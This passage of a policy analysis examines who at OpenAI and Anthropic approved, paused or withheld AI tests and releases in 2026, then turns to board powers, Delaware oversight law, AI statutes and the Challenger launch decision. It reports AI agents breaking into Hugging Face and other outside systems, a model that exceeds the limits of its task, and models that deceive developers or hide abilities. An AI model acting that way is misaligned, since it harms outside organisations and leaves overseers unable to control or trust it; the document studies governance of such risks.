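Outsiders have not been able to settle these points. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. Forlini reports that the company limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, while Casar gives the starting date as 26 June. Either way, they could not examine the warning in May. METR called its access, which included conversations with staff and about 1,300 transcripts, an excellent precedent. But it studied why the agents attacked and did not address why people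 let the test continue.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would require outsiders to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The interviews would probably reveal the most about who approved the test, because an investigator could ask the people who ran it whose permission they had needed.

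### Anthropic's test incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Constantin reports that three Claude models were involved and that Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests. Anthropic found the evidence after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's staff removed some safeguards on purpose, so an executive could have reviewed that choice. The word "misconfigured" matters for judging Anthropic's leaders because, if staff set up a test wrongly by accident, an executive could have approved the plan without learning how the test would run. In that case, having a second engineer check the settings would probably have helped more than a senior leader's approval.

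The main public accounts do not establish who approved Anthropic's tests, what monitoring was missing, or when Amodei and the board heard about the incidents. Senior leaders may have learned of them soon after staff found them. But if Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement, its leaders found out partly because a competitor had an accident.

### Did OpenAI follow its own policy for GPT-5.3-Codex?

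The July break-in also revived an argument from February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach OpenAI's High threshold for hacking. Safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI had skipped protections its framework required for large-scale internal use of such a model. These protections guard against misalignment, in which a model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or hiding its abilities.

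Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that the critics thought the High rating for hacking was enough to require the protections. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when that rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability.

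OpenAI's reading has some basis, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of what it is doing has less opportunity to cause harm by itself. But a model that "has not demonstrated" autonomy may still have it. OpenAI's framework treats one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and the same caution should apply to its autonomy. The company was also interpreting its own voluntary rule, with nobody outside to judge the interpretation. It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group or any executive made that interpretation, but whoever did in effect decided which safeguards the model needed.

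Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI could not use this defence for the July models. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so they should have had the protections even under OpenAI's February reading. OpenAI could still reply that only a small number of employees used the prototype, so its use was not large-scale. But METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents on the message board, and a rule that measures scale by the number of employees would miss much of the activity that a few employees can now start.

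Some experts went further and told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnson agreed, on a plain reading of the framework, but said its vague wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this, but said it was conducting a review with oversight from the board's committee.

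### OpenAI's August pauses

OpenAI's leaders reacted strongly once they knew about the break-in. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the prototype. On 18 August it announced that it had paused training for two weeks on models meant for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI did not say who ordered the pauses, but several senior people defended them. Constantin reports that Altman said it "is a good time to slow down" and that the safety lead Mia Glaese said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Altman evidently knew about the pauses and supported them, which is more than the public record shows for the July test.

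OpenAI justified its caution by citing the break-in and its finding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios reports that OpenAI described the changes as more than a reaction to Hugging Face. This is fair for Astra, because nobody had reported any harm from that model. But OpenAI could have required monitoring of its hacking tests in the spring, and did so only after the break-in.

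The cost was probably considerable. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power, so a training run that used to take 50 days would take about 60 on the same computers. OpenAI also moved staff to safety work and wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum. The company published a list of what it had stopped, but outsiders had little means of checking it. METR and Redwood's study did not cover the pauses, which began after the study period ended on 13 July.

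### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Jain also described what OpenAI was giving up. Developers want a model that keeps working when a task gets difficult, but a very persistent model may exceed what its user has allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but worse at respecting limits than OpenAI wanted. After the agents' behaviour in July, OpenAI was sensible to refuse this trade. It had also said a few days earlier that its models had accessed public information on two American government websites.

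This looks like a "no" based on safety evidence, given before the public had the model. The decision is harder to judge against the four tests of senior scrutiny. Jain saw the evidence or at least a good summary of it, but OpenAI did not name the person who made the decision. Altman may have studied the results himself or accepted Jain's recommendation. The remarks CBS News quotes include no test scores or estimate of lost sales, so outsiders could not check the evidence or the cost.

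They also had no way to tell whether OpenAI had applied the same standard earlier that month. In his letter, Blumenthal complains that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after disclosing that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models, and asks why. OpenAI may have a good answer, since a model that is harder to monitor but stays within its limits could be safer than one that is easy to monitor but often exceeds them. To show that this was its reasoning, OpenAI would have to publish the results for both models and the score that GPT-6.1 Astra needed.

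### Mythos

Anthropic had already held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, for longer. Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held it back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, a blog openly sceptical of Anthropic, he added that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic said in April that it was holding Mythos back because the model was too dangerous for the public.

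Amodei knew about the delay and its cost, though it is unclear from his post whether he made the decision alone or with the board. He described the cost months after the delay had ended, when nobody outside the company could test what would have happened without it. Tech Trenches reports that, despite the delay, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Holding a model back from general release can reduce the number of people who might misuse it, but the company must still control everyone who has early access.

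### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also wanted companies to submit their models to outside evaluation, which Altman endorsed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. The release was awkward but not quite hypocritical, because Amodei was asking companies to slow down together, and one that slows down alone may let a less careful company overtake it. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, called the proposal unrealistic.

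The second part, published on 30 November, included steps Anthropic would take by itself. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. Scripps News reports that Anthropic was also moving technical staff to safety work and building computing systems that would better protect a model's weights from theft.

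Scripps News also reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold on some newer models until the filters that detect misuse improve. That account fits better with Anthropic's recent release of updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

The third measure was a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. The wait does not apply to safety research. Amodei called it an experiment. It should at least give staff time to notice a fault before they use the model to develop its successor.

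He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The best outside evidence for his concern came from METR, which had spent several weeks inside the company and reported in early November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), largely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

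Amodei considered six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News. The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the essay is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little. Tech Trenches acknowledges that funds tracking certain indexes had to buy the stock that day, and the price might have risen further without the delay.

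### Who can check a pause?

Anthropic had already mentioned the pretraining delay before 30 November, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. The company said then that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. In the essay, Amodei also gave better alignment as a reason. The company may have added a second purpose to a delay it had already planned, or it may have included in the prospectus only the reason that most concerned investors.

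The earlier mention makes the essay less impressive as an announcement but the delay more believable. A company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something.

The blog's stronger objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to end the pause. OpenAI likewise set the conditions for its August pauses and judged for itself when it had met them. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but they set no threshold at which the company would stop.

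Suppose a fictional company, Larch, announces on 1 May that it will delay training its next assistant by six weeks for safety reasons. If the computers it needs won't arrive until the middle of June, it couldn't have started sooner anyway. Customers can't distinguish this from a delay that actually postpones training. They also can't tell whether Larch resumed because it had finished its safety work or because a competitor had launched something.

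This doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI did anything of the kind, and a pause can reduce risk even if no outsider can verify it. But a company that wanted people to believe it could give an outside evaluator its planned date, its reasons for stopping and its conditions for restarting before the pause began. The evaluator could then check whether the company had met those conditions. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," and his essay proposes evaluators with "employee-like access", who would be well placed to do this. They could also check compliance with the 14-day rule, which requires someone to decide whether a given experiment counts as safety research.

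### Before or after harm?

The table gives the earliest point at which the public record shows senior leaders paying attention to each case. They may have been involved earlier.

| Case | Earliest known senior attention | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July test | Probably 20 July | Agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Not known, but no later than the disclosure on 30 July | Models had entered outside organisations' systems |
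| GPT-5.3-Codex | Not known | None reported |
| OpenAI's August pauses | Late July or August | After the break-in, but before any reported harm from Astra |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September, if a senior leader decided | None reported from this model |
| Mythos | February, if Amodei's account is complete | None reported |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | By 26 October | None from the new model, which Anthropic had not begun to train |

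Leaders seem to have paid attention to tests late and to releases and large training runs earlier, as Ocasio's theory of attention would predict. A release usually has a date, a meeting and a customer, any of which may bring it to an executive's attention, while a routine test may have none of these until something goes wrong.

The table probably makes the difference look larger than it was, because companies like to announce their caution. A test that no executive examined usually becomes public only if it causes harm, and many such tests presumably cause none. Most of the caution also came after July, when the break-in had made the danger hard to ignore. The delay of Mythos is the main exception, and most of what outsiders know about its cost comes from Amodei.

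## What can boards and laws require of the people who approve a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves in 2026 when to pause and resume. A company's outside directors can make its chief executive delay a release if they hear about it in time. Governments can fine a company that breaks its own safety rules. But the AI laws of late 2026 mostly require a company to make someone responsible for risk, and that person can usually comply without examining any particular release.

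### What a board can do before a release

A board has roughly five powers over a release, and each depends on something that a company can easily lack.

| Power | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Being told | A rule about which releases directors hear of, so that it doesn't depend on an executive thinking to mention them |
| Demanding papers | Directors who know which papers should exist and have time to read them |
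| Delaying | A way to act between meetings, and an agreed condition for ending the delay |
| Reversing | A model that the company can still withdraw |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Staff and investors who will accept the dismissal |

The low-effort powers at the top of the table matter most, because directors can't delay a release they haven't heard of. In November 2022, OpenAI's outside directors had every power in the table, but by Toner's account they found out about ChatGPT on Twitter.

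A board can't easily delay a release between its scheduled meetings. If it meets every 90 days and the company takes a week to go from final test results to release, a scheduled meeting will fall in that week for only about one release in 13. For the rest, somebody has to call a special meeting or let a few directors act for the whole board, which is a good reason to have a committee.

Dismissing the chief executive is a board's strongest power, but probably its least useful for stopping a single release. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors brought him back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Directors who remember this will hesitate to threaten a chief executive with dismissal over one model.

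### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A month after Altman's return, OpenAI published guidelines that let the board hold back a model even if the company's leaders thought it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). Under the guidelines, directors would also receive the relevant safety documents without having to ask.

In May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, so he was helping to review his own decisions. The committee spent 90 days examining the company's safety practices and recommended that it become independent of management. Peters reported in September 2024 that Altman had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, would chair it, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as members. Company leaders would brief the committee on the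 safety tests for major releases, and it could delay a launch.

The committee's powers became a promise to the state in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have objected, so OpenAI negotiated with both. It signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that contains these terms:

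- The committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not what shareholders would earn.
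- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

The first term matters because thresholds cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. The flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 had nothing to do with bioweapons or hacking, so no threshold would have stopped it. The committee could stop an update like that today, if it heard about it. Kolter seems to see his job this way. He told the Associated Press (carried in Fortune, 2025) that the committee's concerns cover "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which would include a badly designed chatbot that harms people's mental health.

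The second term is the hardest to interpret. An approval right could mean that a model can't be released until the committee approves it, or that it will be released unless the committee objects. These two defaults gave Larch very different results. The memorandum leaves the choice between them to a contract that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't settle it either, because it predates the memorandum by six months.

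Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisages a "pretty active role" for the committee. If OpenAI broke the memorandum, California could sue the company in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine, but senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, which gives him regular chances to ask questions.

### Has the committee used its power?

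In the autumn of 2025, Kolter declined to tell reporters whether the committee had ever held back a release, according to UNB. He answered under oath in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

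This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's directors affect its releases. It is also more encouraging than the two formal requests suggest, because asking about missing data is much easier than requesting a delay and apparently had the same effect. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee looks at models, or at least the important ones, before release.

He did not say in his testimony which models were delayed, for how long or what the committee had found. The delays could have been two days to finish a report or two months to fix a fault. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they didn't mind. For at least some models, the directors knew about the release beforehand, asked for evidence and could change the outcome, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen a record of their reasons.

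The committee's role in the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is also unclear. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns behind the delay. The committee may have ordered the delay, approved it or only heard about it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about earlier escapes by the company's agents before they broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to answer this in its first annual report on its mission.

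### The same people on both boards

In September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. The other three members of his committee sat on both boards, so most of the people who can stop a release also help run the company that would lose money if they did. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

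Not For Private Gain counts six of OpenAI's ten directors as having commercial ties to the company or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run banks that buy from OpenAI.

The overlap between the boards shouldn't create a conflict of duties over a release, because the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, and the foundation's directors owe the same duty. Those who sit on both boards must take yearly training about this. The overlap also helps because a director who attends the company's meetings will probably hear about a release sooner.

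However, a rule about directors' motives is hard to enforce because nobody can observe what a director is considering. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director who wants the revenue from a new model can sincerely tell herself that humanity will benefit from it too. Such a rule is most useful when someone has put an improper motive in writing.

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition. OpenAI seems to have met it in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at the company. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

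The foundation's shortage of staff is probably a bigger problem than the overlap between its board and the company's. Lopatto and Field reported from the trial that Kolter testified about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but those people work for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee releases. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

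So the committee relies on evidence from teams that the chief executive can reorganise. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts three safety teams that OpenAI has broken up since 2024, although the company disputes the latest case. Each reorganisation may have been sensible, but the directors would struggle to tell whether the reports they receive had become worse.

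The committee may already have a remedy in the memorandum, which requires the company to give the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Two or three analysts who answered only to Kolter could read the full test results before each release and tell him what the summary had left out.

### Anthropic after its listing

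Anthropic became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. Its founders designed its voting rules, which rely on two special shares, partly to keep investors from pushing the company into decisions that the founders think would harm its mission.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one of Anthropic's two special shares, which lets it appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust should have five trustees. A company belonging to the seven founders holds the other special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder who is still involved has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Investors who bought every ordinary share on the market would still lose any such vote if the founders opposed them.

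This protects a decision to delay. If Anthropic holds back a profitable model for six months, angry shareholders can't vote out the directors. Anthropic also warned them in its prospectus that decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The arrangement offers less protection if the founders themselves are in a hurry, since the four directors whom the trust appoints would then have to stop them.

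Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think the model is unsafe. They can advise the board and the executives to wait. If the directors ignore this advice, the trustees can replace up to four of the seven, and the new majority can order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. Each step is legal, but within four days the trustees would have to find willing replacements, and the replacements would have to read the evidence. The trustees can therefore influence a particular release mostly through the directors they have already chosen. Those directors owe their duties to Anthropic and don't have to vote as the trustees would like.

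Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, looked for a rule requiring release decisions to go to the board. "I don't think I've seen any explicit mandate," he told Stokel-Walker. He also called relying on five trustees a gamble on their character, and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

Even without an explicit rule, Anthropic's directors could take over any release decision, because Delaware law puts a company's business under its board's direction. But they have to know about the decision first. Under Anthropic's policy, they receive the Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk. For an ordinary release, they may depend on an executive deciding to tell them, as OpenAI's directors did in 2022.

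Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that could fill the gap. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan's background seems like good preparation because drug companies can't sell a new product until someone outside the company has examined the evidence.

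The two companies also differ in what a director may take into account. Anthropic says its legal form lets the board balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. An Anthropic director who voted for a somewhat risky release because a delay would cost too much money might be acting within the law, whereas an OpenAI director who did so for the same reason would be breaking the company's rules.

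### The duty to have a system

Shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee a company at all. OpenAI's and Anthropic's companies are both incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed this duty mostly through cases about medicine, ice cream and aeroplanes. (Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, so these decisions don't bind it directly.)

The duty takes its name from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after its staff had made illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can fail in this duty either by never setting up such a system or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness,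 and the *Caremark* judge called this possibly the hardest claim in company law to win.

For two decades, courts threw out nearly all such claims at an early stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them easier to bring. Blue Bell Creameries made almost only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria bacteria in its products killed three people. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the minutes of the board's meetings showed no regular discussion of food safety. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject, and no rule about what managers had to report. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had kept the board informed about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient for a danger so central to the business and let the case go ahead.

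The *Boeing* decision of 2021 applied the same reasoning to the two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. According to the shareholders, the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the case proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither case ended with a court finding that the directors had broken their duty.

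Safety is surely as central to a company that makes dangerous AI models as it is to one that makes ice cream. A board that learned about such models only when an executive chose to mention them would be in a weak position today. A committee that met regularly and received safety reports would do much to meet the board's duty to oversee safety.

The duty requires little more than this. Directors don't have to see the evidence for each release or decide wisely, so the duty addresses inattention but does little about recklessness. If directors read everything and approve a dangerous model because a competitor is about to launch one, the courts usually won't intervene, since judges rarely second-guess an informed business decision made in good faith.

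One important exception is that directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, however profitable that would be. California now requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. A director who knowingly allows a release that would breach the framework could therefore face a much stronger claim than one who merely approved a bad idea.

In 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty of oversight to executives, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. He ruled that the former head of human resources owed this duty within his own area, and that executives must pass serious warnings upwards. The claims against the company's directors failed soon afterwards because the directors had acted once they knew of the problem.

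The ruling could matter for releases because a company's top executives usually hear bad news before its directors do. A head of product who learned of a serious danger and hid it from the board to protect a launch date might be liable. But a claim over what happened at Larch would fail, because the tester isn't an executive and each person who shortened his warning was only trying to write a clear report. The duty covers an executive who hides a result in bad faith, but when a result gets lost, usually no one has acted in bad faith.

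Shareholder suits also do little for the public. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf and the company gets the money, so they must show that the company itself was harmed. Anthropic has many more shareholders who could bring such a case now that it is listed. OpenAI's foundation has no shareholders, but in Delaware the attorney general represents the people a non-profit exists to benefit. The state's Department of Justice notes that for OpenAI this means "all of humanity".

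### What AI law asks for

AI laws apply whether or not a shareholder sues. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the European and Californian rules for employees of AI companies. The table adds New York's law and the agreement that six companies signed at the White House.

| Rule | Who is bound | From when | Penalty | What it asks of senior people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
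| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Under the EU's AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Defined roles in overseeing and managing risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | A published framework, and regular sight of employees' warnings |
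| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Much the same, with a more detailed framework |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | September 2026 | None | A board committee |

### Four jobs under the EU Code

The EU Code goes furthest in describing who should do what. A company that signs it is choosing one way of complying with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign and must show that it complies by other means. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for the gravest risks into four jobs:

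- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. A committee of the board would normally do this.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves. It belongs to executives who run the activities that create them, such as research and product development.
- Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking on them. At least one executive should have this job, and that person should not also run research or products.
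- Assurance means telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the whole arrangement works. Internal or outside auditors can do this.

At Larch, the executive in charge of products would own the risk from the assistant, and a different executive would check how he managed it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such separation at the final step, because the chief executive may designate the person who wants the release to make the decision. The Code separates the people who manage risk from those who monitor it, but it doesn't specify which of them must approve a release.

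Measure 8.2 requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, companies should let employees challenge decisions about risk and keep risk staff independent enough to estimate risks honestly. These are good aims, but a regulator would have trouble proving that a company had missed them. An anonymous survey showing that testers were afraid to speak up would be useful evidence.

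A different part of the Code may improve release decisions more. It recommends that the people who test a model get at least 20 business days, or four weeks, with it before release. Some of o3's testers reportedly had less than one week. A regulator can count days much more easily than measure a company's culture. The Code also calls for a company to explain to the EU's AI Office how it decided to go ahead with a model. This comes close to requiring a record of the reasons, although the public may never see it.

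The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary are responsible for oversight for European purposes. They could presumably refuse to offer a model in the EU, though that would take some courage after the parent company had announced a release date. When OpenAI makes a material change to its framework for complying with these laws, it presents the change to the Irish directors and to Kolter's committee "for oversight", which seems to give them less than a right to reject it.

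### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 instead lets each company write its own rules and then holds the company to them. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and governs itself, and it can be fined for not following it. The law doesn't specify who must approve a release, so what senior people have to do depends on what their company's framework promises. If the framework said the chief executive would read every safety report, she would have to do so.

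This gives a careful company a reason to promise little. OpenAI designated the newer and narrower of its two frameworks for compliance with SB 53, but the rules about who approves a release are in the older one. It is unclear whether a court would treat those rules as legally binding. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down" and points out that it gives the Safety Advisory Group much less to decide.

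The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it is to establish even a simple breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by skipping the disputed safeguards. The group's founder said the law sets such a low floor that falling below it would be "especially embarrassing". OpenAI denied the accusation. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not say whether it agreed with the accusation.

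SB 53 requires one form of senior attention. Large developers must let employees who work on risk report serious dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with the company's executives and directors at least once a quarter. The person who made the report also gets monthly updates. No product manager can stop the reports from reaching the directors, but the process is slow. If a tester reports a catastrophic danger on 10 April in a model due out on 14 April, the directors might not hear of it until the end of June.

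New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Few companies would report a disaster to a regulator without telling their chief executive, so the shorter deadline may mean she learns of an accident sooner, though still after the release.

Illinois has chosen to rely on audits. An auditor can establish whether a company held the reviews it promised and whether the right person signed the papers, so an audit would have exposed a missing approval like the one for Microsoft's test in India. But an auditor who finds a signature can't easily tell whether the executive read anything before signing.

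### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on the most powerful AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord probably changes little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had such committees. It could matter more at xAI, whose policy didn't clearly identify anyone who could hold back a model. But a committee also needs advance notice of releases from executives, the authority to stop a release, and help reading the evidence. Kolter's committee has taken years to acquire these and still partly lacks them. A company could truthfully report that it had kept its commitment after appointing three directors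 who meet twice a year, even if they had none of these things.

### Who pays for a breach

None of these rules guarantees that a senior leader will examine the evidence before a release. The EU Code comes closest, since it puts a board committee and particular executives in charge of risk and gives testers time to work. But a company could satisfy it with a committee that reviews the general process without discussing any specific model.

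The size of the fines also matters. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The European maximum for the same company is 3%, or $300 million, which is enough for a finance director to ask about a release even if the chief executive doesn't. If releasing two weeks early would bring in $50 million, the company could treat the California fine as a modest expense, but the European maximum would be a serious deterrent.

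Under these AI laws, the company pays any fine, and an executive who approved a release without reading the evidence would owe nothing herself. Some banking regulators, by contrast, can fine the responsible manager personally.

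## What have spaceflight and banking done to make senior people answerable?

NASA and British banking have both tried to make senior people answer for dangerous decisions. NASA changed how warnings reach its leaders after losing two space shuttles, and Britain made named managers personally liable after the 2008 financial crisis and a series of banking scandals.

### Challenger's four levels of review

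The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber O-ring seal in a booster rocket had failed to contain hot gas. The presidential commission that investigated, often called the Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its report to how NASA had decided to launch.

NASA's flight readiness review had four levels.

| Level | Who | What they did |
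|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, such as Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters | Certified in writing that their parts were ready |
| III | NASA's project managers, such as Lawrence Mulloy for the boosters | Checked and endorsed the certificates |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme | Collected the endorsements for every part |
| I | Jesse Moore, NASA's head of spaceflight | Chaired the final review, about two weeks before launch |

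A management team took over for the last 48 hours, met the day before launch and encouraged people to report new problems. As written, this procedure was stricter than the release procedure of any leading AI company today.

Since December 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. After a flight came back with a damaged seal in 1985, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. The papers for Challenger's reviews were several inches thick, but none of them mentioned the O-ring problems.

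### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. They feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past some of them. That evening Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, told NASA by telephone that Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F.

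NASA's staff challenged him. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the boosters from the earlier cold flight, had found jet-black grease between the seals. But when someone asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and someone else pointed out that another flight had leaked at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and that with a 53°F limit NASA might have to wait until April.

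Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers made the final decision without the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching.

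Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, so NASA never formally overruled its contractor. The Presidential Commission concluded that the managers did so at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lund explained that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove they would fail, and he couldn't. Larch's tester was in the same position with his three bad trials.

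### Why Moore and Aldrich did not hear of it

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, could have told Aldrich. His own deputy had advised him to, and he later confirmed to the investigators that the decision not to escalate the matter was his.

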